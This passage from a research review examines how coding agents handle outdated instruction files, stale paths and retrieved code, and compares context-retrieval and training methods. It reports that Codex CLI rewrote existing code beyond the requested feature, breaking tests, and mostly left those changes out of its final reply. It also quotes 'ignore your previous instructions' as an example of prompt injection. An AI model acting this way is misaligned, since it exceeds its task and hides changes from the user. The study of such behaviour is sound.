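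Each of the 16 kinds of choice came up in both directions. In some projects the code used logging and the file required `print`, while in others it was the reverse. A model's general preference for logging therefore couldn't explain the results.

Xu and Wu ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Sol in Codex CLI. Each agent did every project four times, twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs. That file applies to all of the user's projects. The sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency in its final reply.

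| Measure | Claude Code, no sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, no sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

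Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices (649 of 720) followed the outdated file, 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither. Agents followed far fewer of the rules in SWE-CC, but there they could skip a rule, whereas here they had to pick one of two conventions.

Claude Code pointed out the conflict between CLAUDE.md and the existing code in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. In one reply, it listed four existing modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", treating the file as the standard. It followed the file less than half the time on only two kinds of choice, those about money and those about configuration.

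Codex CLI rarely mentioned the conflict. In a quarter of its runs without the sentence, it rewrote existing code to match the file. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, and the original tests failed after 17 of the 20 rewrites. In one project, the agent replaced a named set of columns with plain strings, as the file required, so the tests could no longer import the set.

With the sentence, 91.4% of all choices followed the code and the rewrites stopped. The sentence contained one instruction about priority and another about reporting. The reporting instruction probably made little difference for Claude Code, because it had already reported nearly every conflict without changing its choices.

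### Outdated commands and paths in real projects

An agent has a chance to notice an outdated path, because the path fails as soon as the agent uses it, whereas code that follows an outdated convention still runs. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three lines with outdated paths from real projects. Each line had been correct until developers moved some code, and each stayed in its file through at least two later edits.

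The researchers planted small bugs in the three projects and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both in Claude Code, to fix them. They used 22 tasks, for a total of 732 runs. They left the outdated line in the file in a third of the runs, corrected it in another third, and removed it in the rest. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent used the old path.

| Outdated line | Left in place | Corrected | Removed |
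|---|---|---|---|
| Command for running tests (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a source file (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents used an outdated line when the task led them to it. Every pyflow task ended with running the tests, whereas no cog task needed the file with the wrong location. On aghub, the agents looked in the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague. When the report named the faulty function and gave its correct location, Haiku still looked there in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20.

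The outdated test command was misleading because its failure looked like a success. The command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. But agents had used a second command to shorten the output, and the system reported that the second command had worked. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with this line, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

Of the 133 runs in which an agent used an old path, 130 later reached the right one, a median of two tool calls after the first mistake. Agents fixed the bug in at least 240 of 244 runs with each version of the file, so the outdated lines had no visible effect on success.

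Sonnet did slightly more work with the outdated test command, making 7.8 tool calls per run compared with 5.8 when the command was correct. Mehtiyev and colleagues treat this difference as exploratory because it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show any difference. Removing the command did not reduce Sonnet's work, because the model then had to work out how to run the tests.

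No agent repaired an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, or suggested correcting the outdated line. Only 21 of the 133 final replies mentioned the problem. The agents had been asked to fix a bug, which was a reason to leave the file alone, and some of Haiku's replies gave that reason for not changing other outdated passages. But the wrong line is still there for the next session, and a maintainer who sees only a working fix won't know about it.

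### Outdated code in the prompt

Code can also be out of date when it reaches a model, for example because a search index still contains an old version of the project. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, tested this with 17 helper functions from five Python projects whose developers had changed the arguments those functions take. The model had to complete a short function that calls one of these helpers, and the prompt did not indicate whether a snippet was old or new.

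The researchers tested two older models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GPT-4.1 mini, under five conditions. They checked whether each answer called the helper in its old form, its current form or neither.

| Snippets in the prompt | Qwen: old form | Qwen: current form | GPT-4.1 mini: old form | GPT-4.1 mini: current form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | 0 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| Outdated only | 15 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 1 of 17 |
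| None | 0 of 17 | 1 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 1 of 17 |
| Both, current first | 4 of 17 | – | 5 of 17 | – |
| Both, outdated first | 4 of 17 | – | 5 of 17 | – |

When given only the outdated snippet, Qwen used the old form in 88.2% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 mini in 76.5%. Without a snippet, neither model used the old form, although nearly all of their answers were wrong in some other way. The outdated code therefore caused this particular kind of mistake. In one task, both the old snippet and the answer called `chop_cells` with two arguments, but the current version needs three.

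The prompt asked the models to use the snippets and gave them no way of knowing that the code was old, so these high rates don't show poor judgment. In the last two conditions, the only ones that contain a disagreement, the error rate fell to 23.5% for Qwen and 29.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, and the order of the snippets did not change the totals.

It is unclear how the models told the two versions apart. In 22 of the 28 answers based on outdated code, the model left out a newly added argument, so the current version was usually the longer one. A preference for longer code could have produced much of the improvement. The sample is also very small, and the researchers excluded two tasks that Qwen failed with the current snippet. With those tasks included, Qwen's error rate on outdated snippets was 78.9%.

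### Does an instruction outrank the code?

Xu and Wu attribute their results to how the instruction file and the code reach the model. Claude Code puts the instruction file in a user message, with a note that its instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex CLI uses the same kind of message without that note. The code reaches the model only when the agent opens a file, and it arrives as tool output (text that a program returns to the model).

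Developers train models to give tool output less authority than a user's message. This protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides a command such as "ignore your previous instructions" in a web page or file. According to Xu and Wu, a side effect is that an outdated rule in the instruction file has more authority than the code that contradicts it, because the rule counts as an instruction and the code counts as tool output.

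OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions and other input by authority. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. Guidelines that context can override come next. Tool output comes last and has no authority of its own.

However, the ranking concerns instructions inside tool output, which the model should treat as information. A module that uses logging is evidence of how the project works, not an instruction, so the ranking is no reason to disregard it. The Model Spec also has an exception for coding, under which a user who requests a feature implicitly gives authority to the project's AGENTS and README files and to relevant code comments. This supports following an instruction file in general, but the Model Spec excludes any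 instruction that the model suspects is mistaken.

Xu and Wu predicted from their account that agents would follow the project's file even after noticing its conflict with the code, and that a sentence giving the code priority would reverse their choices. Both predictions were correct. The sentence came before the file in the prompt, so recency doesn't explain its effect.

Other explanations lead to the same predictions, though. The file has an explicit rule, whereas the code only has examples, and an agent may prefer rules to examples wherever they come from. Or it may take the mismatch as a sign that the developers plan to change the code. In either case, an agent that follows instructions would still obey a sentence about which source to prefer. The experiment therefore fits the interpretation without ruling out the alternatives. A test of the interpretation would keep the rule's wording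 and change only how it reaches the agent, for example by putting it in an ordinary document that the agent opens with a tool.

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) put a project's written rules in a file called STYLE.md, and existing modules in the project contradicted some of them. Agents in two harnesses followed the written rule on every disputed point in all 39 trials. Claude Code doesn't load a file of that name automatically, so the rules probably reached the agents as tool output, just as the code did. If so, the way the rules arrived can't explain why the agents followed them over the code. But at least some of the tasks included an instruction to read the file, which may have given it an instruction's authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the agents favored the rules because of their authority, the form of the text or the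 order of reading.

They also measured what agents do without a competing rule. The table shows the share of decisions in which the agent used the better of two practices.

| Written rules in the project | Better practice used |
|---|---|
| Rules that agree with the code's good practice | 100% |
| None, only code that demonstrates the good practice | 33% |
| Rules that require the worse practice | 0% |

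The ranking could explain the drop from 33% to 0%, but not the other two thirds of decisions, in which the agents didn't copy the code's practice even with no written rules to outrank it. Xu and Wu did no runs without an instruction file, so it is unknown how often their agents would have followed the code if nothing had contradicted it.

How close a source is to the task seems to matter as well as its rank. In *Experience Rot* (2026), which studied a different kind of task, agents had a record of using a service in a way that no longer worked. Accurate documentation raised their success rate to 99% when it was in the user's latest message, but only to 54% or 55% when it was in the system prompt or a tool description. This is hard to explain by rank alone, because a system prompt normally outranks a user's message, so documentation there should have worked at least as well.

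### What the developers' published rules imply

The Model Spec passages date from October 2025, and later revisions may have changed them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which outdated instructions often rest on. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that a further revision on October 29 reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent.

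The 2025 text includes advice for handling uncertain instructions in files. If an instruction is clearly intended and carries little risk, the model should follow it. If it might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask first. In other cases, the model should act on its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption and uncertainty" in its final answer.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives more general guidance on how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, including standards they wouldn't think to mention. For example, a user probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language. Claude should also point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them.

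By that standard, a project's usual way of reporting errors or storing amounts of money is an unstated expectation. The instruction file normally deserves more weight because someone took the trouble to write its expectations down. But if every module contradicts the file, the most plausible explanation may be that nobody updated it.

Suppose the instruction file for Python String Utils required a `ValueError` when the input is not a string, but all the existing functions raised `InvalidInputError`. An agent asked to write `camel_case_to_snake` could use either error in the new function and mention the conflict in its reply. It would not need to ask first, because a developer can easily change one line. Changing the error in every existing function could break programs that catch `InvalidInputError`, so the agent should ask before doing that. If nobody is available to answer, as in Xu and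 Wu's unattended runs, it should leave the existing functions alone.

Claude Code came close to following this advice in the experiment. It chose one interpretation, reported the conflict and left the existing code unchanged, though its interpretation may not have been the more plausible one. Codex CLI's rewrites are much harder to defend, because the user had asked for a feature and got changes to a median of nine existing files. In at least 18 of those 20 runs, Codex CLI didn't mention the conflict in its final reply.

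### Should the agent follow the file or the code?

The best reason to follow the file is that it may describe where the project is going. A team that wants to move from `print` to logging has to write the new rule down before most of the code complies with it. If agents always copied the existing code, they would add to the migration work. Existing code also contains habits that the developers don't want repeated.

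For this reason, the 90.1% in Xu and Wu's experiment is not an error rate. They designed the file to be the outdated source, but they mention no dates or version history from which an agent could have known this. The conflict between `print` and logging could equally have come from a planned migration. Xu and Wu recommend their sentence for all of a user's projects, but they didn't test it on any project where the file was right and the code was due to change. In such a project, the sentence would probably make agents write the old convention.

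The argument for following the code is that it is what runs. Other modules and tests depend on its conventions, so a new function that stores money differently from the rest can produce wrong totals. Instruction files also tend to lag behind the code. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which developers never modified 73.8% of such files after adding them. An unedited file can still be accurate, but another study they cite found that in 23.0% of 356 repositories, the instruction files referred to code that seemed to no longer exist.

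An agent can often get better evidence from the project's version history. If the developers changed the code after writing the rule, the rule is probably outdated. If they added the rule recently and the code is older, the rule more likely describes a planned change. The dates are not conclusive, because an old line can get a new date when someone reformats it or copies it from another file. If the dates don't resolve the conflict, matching the existing code is usually safer for conventions that other modules depend on, such as error types or the format of stored data. For the wording of a log message or the style of an import, either choice does little harm as long as the agent tells the developer about the conflict.

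## What makes models use project context more?

One sentence about priority changed which source Xu and Wu's agents followed, and a list of interfaces more than doubled how often Qwen3.7-plus reused its own functions. Both remedies are simple, but someone has to know which source to trust or which functions to list. Other remedies change how software selects the context, how the prompt presents it, how developers train the model, or what feedback the model gets on its first attempt.

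### Searching for dependencies instead of similar text

Hydra, the retrieval method from Le-Anh and colleagues, predicts which code a new function will call. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the repository into whole functions, classes and variables.
2. It takes as candidates everything in the current file and in the files that this file imports.
3. A small model reads the new function's signature and docstring next to each candidate and estimates the probability that the function will use it. Hydra keeps every candidate above 25%, because a missing dependency does more harm than an extra one.
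4. It adds the five pieces of code that best match the description by shared words, as examples of usage.

The small model learned from 2,864 Python repositories, whose finished functions show which candidates the developers used. The fourth step matters because a function's definition doesn't show how the project calls it. For example, when the task is to write `snake_case_to_camel`, the small model finds the dependencies, and word matching finds `camel_case_to_snake`, which calls similar dependencies.

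The table shows the share of needed dependencies that each search found on RepoExec. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of code.

| Type of dependency | Word matching | Embeddings | Hydra's dependency search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 65.2% | 69.6% | 94.2% |
| Classes | 66.7% | 52.0% | 89.2% |
| Variables | 31.7% | 38.3% | 91.6% |
| All | 53.8% | 54.8% | 92.2% |

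Similarity search misses most variables because their definitions rarely share words with the task description. Le-Anh and colleagues add that developers train many embedding models on whole functions, which would also explain why embeddings do worse on classes.

Finding the dependencies had a surprisingly small effect on the code. These are the RepoExec results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Retrieval method | pass@1 | DIR |
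|---|---|---|
| Word matching on fixed-size chunks | 14.03 | – |
| Word matching on whole functions, classes and variables | 20.79 | 49.67 |
| Embeddings | 19.89 | 46.38 |
| Dependency search alone | 21.97 | 52.24 |
| Hydra (dependency search and word matching) | 23.32 | 53.46 |

Almost three quarters of the total gain in pass@1 came from the first change, which was to stop cutting functions into pieces. In one task, the chunks included a file system's `isdir` and `listdir` methods but not `exists`, and the model invented a method called `isfile`.

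The dependency search then raised the share of needed dependencies found from 54% to 92%, but DIR rose by less than three points, so most of the newly found code went unused. Noise may be part of the reason, since the search returned about eight unneeded pieces of code for each needed one. A 7-billion-parameter model may also be too weak to benefit. In the CrossCoder study, Hydra more than doubled DIR with three newer models, but the baseline had no project context.

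The second step also makes the benchmark easier than real work. RepoExec removes the body of a finished function but keeps the file's import lines, some of which may be there only for that function. A developer writing a new function may need a file that nobody has imported yet, and Hydra wouldn't search that file.

### Following links and removing noise

Pan and colleagues designed Rivet for agents that can receive only 4,000 or 8,000 tokens of selected context. Rivet first picks six files that seem close to the task, based on shared words, related meaning and imports. It then follows links to the definitions those files use, the code that calls them, and the project's configuration. If the result is too long, Rivet shortens the less important functions to signatures or summaries before it drops anything.

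One RepoExec task is to write `get_user_config` from Cookiecutter, a tool that creates projects from templates. The description explains which settings take priority but doesn't mention `get_config()`, the existing function that reads and merges them. Rivet found `get_config()` by following a link from the target file, and the model's code called it and returned a copy of the default settings. With context from other methods, the model's code parsed the settings file again or returned the shared defaults directly, which other code could then change by accident.

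Rivet had the highest pass@1 in all 16 combinations of four models, two benchmarks and two length limits. Its lead over the best competing method averaged 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and limit. The smallest lead, for GPT-5-mini on RepoExec, was a single problem. Removing the link-following step lowered pass@1 by 16.8 points on average.

It is less clear which types of link matter. Removing any one type lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score by less than half a point on DevEval but by 8 to 10 points on RepoExec. Removing configuration files alone lowered the RepoExec score by 8 points, although a single small function seldom depends on them.

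Pan and colleagues also tested Hydra, which did worse than plain similarity search in 15 of the 16 combinations. The length limit probably explains some of this, because doubling it raised Hydra's DevEval scores by 5.5 to 10.6 points but barely changed those of plain search. Hydra retrieves many unneeded results, which may have crowded out useful code under the shorter limit. However, Pan and colleagues developed a competing method, and Hydra's developers did not choose the test setup.

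To filter out noise, *MRCoder* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) divides the retrieved code into groups of four pieces, and a small model drafts the function from each group. The method keeps the pieces that define or call functions used in the draft, plus the piece most similar to the draft. A larger model then writes the final code from what remains.

The next table shows how many of CoderEval's 230 Python tasks Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved as the search returned more code.

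| Pieces of code retrieved | All of it in the prompt: pass@1 | Tokens | After MRCoder's filter: pass@1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.4% | – | 24.4% | – |
| 3 | 31.7% | 1,700 | 37.8% | 1,200 |
| 5 | 37.0% | 3,100 | 40.0% | 1,900 |
| 7 | 35.2% | 4,600 | 39.6% | 2,700 |
| 10 | 33.5% | 7,300 | 38.7% | 3,600 |

Adding more than five pieces of code made the results worse, and the filter removed much of that loss. MRCoder also reuses the small model's draft to speed up the larger model, which cut the total time by up to 52%.

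The filter may discard a helper's definition if the small model rewrites the helper instead of calling it. For example, if the small model's draft contains its own camel-case check and no call to `is_camel_case`, the larger model may never receive the definition of `is_camel_case`, which could keep it from using the function.

No experiment compares Rivet with MRCoder, but both papers tested LongCodeZip on DevEval. Rivet beat it by 9 to 15 points, while MRCoder's results ranged from 4.6 points better to 1.3 points worse. The models and the sets of tasks differed, so this is only weak evidence that finding connected code helps more than filtering similar code.

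### Placing the function inside the code that calls it

Code that calls a function shows what the function has to return and which errors it should raise. *In Line with Context* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces InlineCoder, which presents this information by having the model draft the function, then replacing each call to it with the body of the draft.

Suppose a project has this function, which calls `camel_case_to_snake`:

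```python
def column_name(label):
    try:
        name = camel_case_to_snake(label)
    except InvalidInputError:
        name = 'unnamed'
    return name
```

Suppose also that the model's draft is a single line based on a common recipe. After the replacement, the prompt contains:

```python
def column_name(label):
    try:
        result = re.sub('([a-z0-9])([A-Z])', r'\1_\2', label).lower()
        name = result
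    except InvalidInputError:
        name = 'unnamed'
    return name
```

The draft's input is now called `label`, and its return value is now called `result`. The mistake is now easier to see. Nothing in the `try` block can raise `InvalidInputError`, so if `label` is the number 5, the program will crash instead of using the name "unnamed".

InlineCoder also searches the repository for functions whose names resemble the calls in the draft and adds those functions to the prompt. Finally, it estimates the model's confidence in the draft and, depending on the result, prompts the model to keep the draft, use part of it or consider starting again.

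With DeepSeek-V3 on RepoExec, the wording of the generated code became much closer to the reference solutions, raising the text-similarity score BLEU from 31.57 to 43.41. The score for matching the names used in the reference solutions hardly changed, from 72.50 to 72.84. On DevEval, DIR rose from 69.21 to 71.86. Hu and colleagues didn't report pass rates because they found that test results varied between runs for reasons unrelated to the model.

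In Pan and colleagues' experiment, InlineCoder beat plain similarity search by 4.8 to 6.8 points in seven of eight comparisons with 8,000 tokens of context, and tied in the other. With 4,000 tokens, it was better in four and worse in four. InlineCoder shows both the original calling code and the version with the draft, which takes a lot of space.

How the context is presented does seem to matter. When Hu and colleagues kept the calling functions but didn't insert the draft into them, BLEU on DevEval fell from 57.12 to 52.35, almost as low as without the calling functions (51.34). But the method needs existing calls to the function. In the benchmarks, researchers erase a function that the project already uses, whereas a new function often has no callers yet. Even in DevEval, only about 22% of the functions had callers.

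### Training on functions paired with their dependencies

Hai and colleagues tried to teach models to use supplied code. They collected functions from 1,555 popular repositories, placed each function's dependencies before it, as in RepoExec, and trained four models on 150,000 such examples. For some examples, they included only the dependencies' signatures.

| Model | Full context: pass@1 | Full context: DIR | Signatures only: pass@1 | Signatures only: DIR |
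|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 19.04 → 20.20 | 48.22 → 61.66 | 14.82 → 20.31 | 44.54 → 70.30 |
| StarCoder | 28.08 → 29.43 | 58.67 → 69.80 | 25.49 → 28.73 | 56.67 → 71.48 |
| StarCoder2 | 27.77 → 28.45 | 60.57 → 69.76 | 23.27 → 27.27 | 53.49 → 73.98 |
| CodeLlama-13b-Python | 38.65 → 38.85 | 62.26 → 68.89 | 35.66 → 36.93 | 62.67 → 73.19 |

With full context, StarCoder's DIR rose by 11 points, but its pass@1 rose by only 1.35 points, or about five of the 355 problems. CodeLlama's pass@1 rose by the equivalent of less than one problem.

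This casts some doubt on the claim that better use of context leads to more correct code. If leaving out dependencies caused many of the failures, a large rise in DIR should have fixed more of them. The models may have called the right functions incorrectly, or the newly used dependencies may have been functions like `is_string`, which a model can replace without failing a test. The training could also have weakened some other skill, hiding part of the benefit.

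The results with signatures alone are better, with gains of 1.3 to 5.5 points in pass@1, but the training also made the models familiar with that prompt format. A higher DIR didn't reliably mean better code. After training, all four models had a higher DIR with signatures than with full context, but three of them passed fewer tests with signatures.

Using more of a project's functions can still make the code easier to maintain, even if it passes no more tests, but only if the calls are useful, which DIR doesn't measure. In the training examples, the developers had used every dependency in the prompt, so a model could do well by learning to call whatever it is given. This would also raise its DIR on RepoExec, because DIR has no penalty for unnecessary calls. In a real project, where a search like Hydra's returns mostly unneeded code, calling whatever is given would do harm. Hai and colleagues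 observed that instruction-tuned models with a high DIR often wrote overly complex code and used dependencies incorrectly.

Adding a few plausible but unneeded functions to each prompt would test whether models make needless calls. A score that counts such calls would also help, and Hu and colleagues report an F1 score that compares all the calls in the generated code with those in the reference solution. InlineCoder raised this score from 60.67 to 62.88, about as much as it raised DIR, so its small gain in DIR probably didn't come from needless calls.

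### Rewarding the right names

Reinforcement learning can target the choice between the current file and the rest of the project. In the method of Dai and colleagues, called IntentCoder, the model first writes a short guess about what the developer intends, then completes one line. It makes six attempts at each task. The main part of the reward is

$$R = (1 + F_1) \times S$$

$S$ measures how similar the model's line is to the developers' line, from 0 to 1, and $F_1$ measures how well the names in the two lines match. Suppose the developers wrote `processPurchase(product, quantity)` and the model wrote `processData(product, quantity)`. The text is about 80% similar and two of the three names match, so the reward is about 1.3, compared with 2 for the correct line. With similarity alone, the rewards would be 0.8 and 1, so calling the wrong function would reduce the reward by about 20% instead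 of about a third.

The training also loosens the usual limit on how far a model may drift from its original behaviour, but only for tokens to which the model gave a low probability and that appeared in its better attempts. These tokens are often the names that differ between attempts.

| Version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Java, exact match | Python, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.80% | 19.97% |
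| Ordinary supervised training | 37.43% | 31.53% |
| Reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward | 37.50% | 35.13% |
| IntentCoder | 42.47% | 35.93% |

In Python, ordinary reinforcement learning produced nearly all of the improvement. The new reward and the looser limit added less than a point there, but about five points in Java.

Dai and colleagues also wanted to reduce the number of right answers that become wrong when the prompt includes other files. For Qwen in Java, that number fell from 128 to 58. However, the totals show that they compared the trained model with the original model's answers from the current file:

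$$631 - 58 + 701 = 1{,}274$$

The original model got 631 lines right without the other files, and the trained model got 1,274 right with them. Any training that improves the model in general would reduce the losses in this comparison, and ordinary reinforcement learning reduced them to 54. To show that the model had become better at ignoring distracting code, the researchers would have to test the trained model without the other files too. CoLA was tested this way, and most of its gain did not depend on the other files.

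### Feedback on the first attempt

Hai and colleagues also let three models correct their RepoExec answers. After each attempt, the model received the error messages and a request to fix the code.

| Round | GPT-3.5 | WizardCoder | CodeLlama-13b-Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 27.04 | 34.37 | 39.44 |
| After one correction | 36.34 | 40.85 | 39.44 |
| After two | 40.00 | 41.69 | 39.44 |
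| After three | 41.97 | 42.54 | 39.44 |

GPT-3.5 gained 15 points in pass@1 and WizardCoder gained 8, far more than the fine-tuned models did. Both also gained more than 7 points in DIR. CodeLlama-13b-Python, a base model, didn't improve, probably because it wasn't trained to follow instructions such as "fix this error".

An error message can point a model to project code that it overlooked. If a test calls `camel_case_to_snake` with the number 5 and reports that it expected `InvalidInputError`, the model has a reason to look for that name in the prompt. This helps only when a test covers the case. If the messages come from the same tests that determine the score, they also reveal requirements that a developer might never have written down.

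Tests can't detect a private copy of `is_camel_case` that works, but other automatic checks could. RepoReuse has a program that detects rewritten logic, and SWE-CC has programs that check a project's rules. Both studies used these programs to score finished work, but an agent could run similar ones before submitting its code. DIR and the reuse rate can't be used this way because they require a reference solution, which doesn't exist for new work.

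Such checks would have to be accurate, and many of those that Voria and colleagues reviewed were not. A faulty check distorts the score when used in a benchmark, and can lead an agent to change correct code when used as feedback.

### Which remedies have worked on current agents?

The evidence for agents is much narrower than the number of methods suggests.

| Remedy | Newest models tested | Tested with agents? | Best evidence of a benefit |
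|---|---|---|---|
| Rivet | DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3.5-397B, MiMo-V2.5 | Yes | Higher pass rates than eight other methods |
| InlineCoder | The same four | Yes | Higher pass rates with 8,000 tokens |
| Hydra | The same four, GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2.5 | Yes | Higher pass rates and DIR than with no project context, outside agents |
| MRCoder | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | No | Higher pass rates from shorter prompts |
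| Training on dependencies | StarCoder2, CodeLlama | No | Higher DIR |
| IntentCoder | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | No | More lines that match the original |
| Debugging rounds | GPT-3.5, WizardCoder | No | Higher pass rates and DIR |

The evidence is strongest for Rivet, although the four models it was tested with were not among the strongest available by December 2026. It also needs no extra model calls to select the code. On RepoExec, even with the 4,000-token limit, GPT-5-mini with Rivet solved slightly more problems than GPT-5 without it, at about a sixth of the cost. Much of that saving presumably comes from using the cheaper model. Pan and colleagues don't report how the same four models did in the harness with no selected context, so it is uncertain how much Rivet helps an agent that can search for itself.

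The debugging experiment used old models, but coding agents now routinely use its method, running their code and correcting it as they work. The agents in RepoReuse could do this but still left relevant functions unused.

Rivet's effect on reuse is also unknown, because Pan and colleagues measured only pass rates. Selected context could lead an agent to look through fewer files, as RepoReuse's interface list did, if the agent assumes that the context includes everything relevant in the project.
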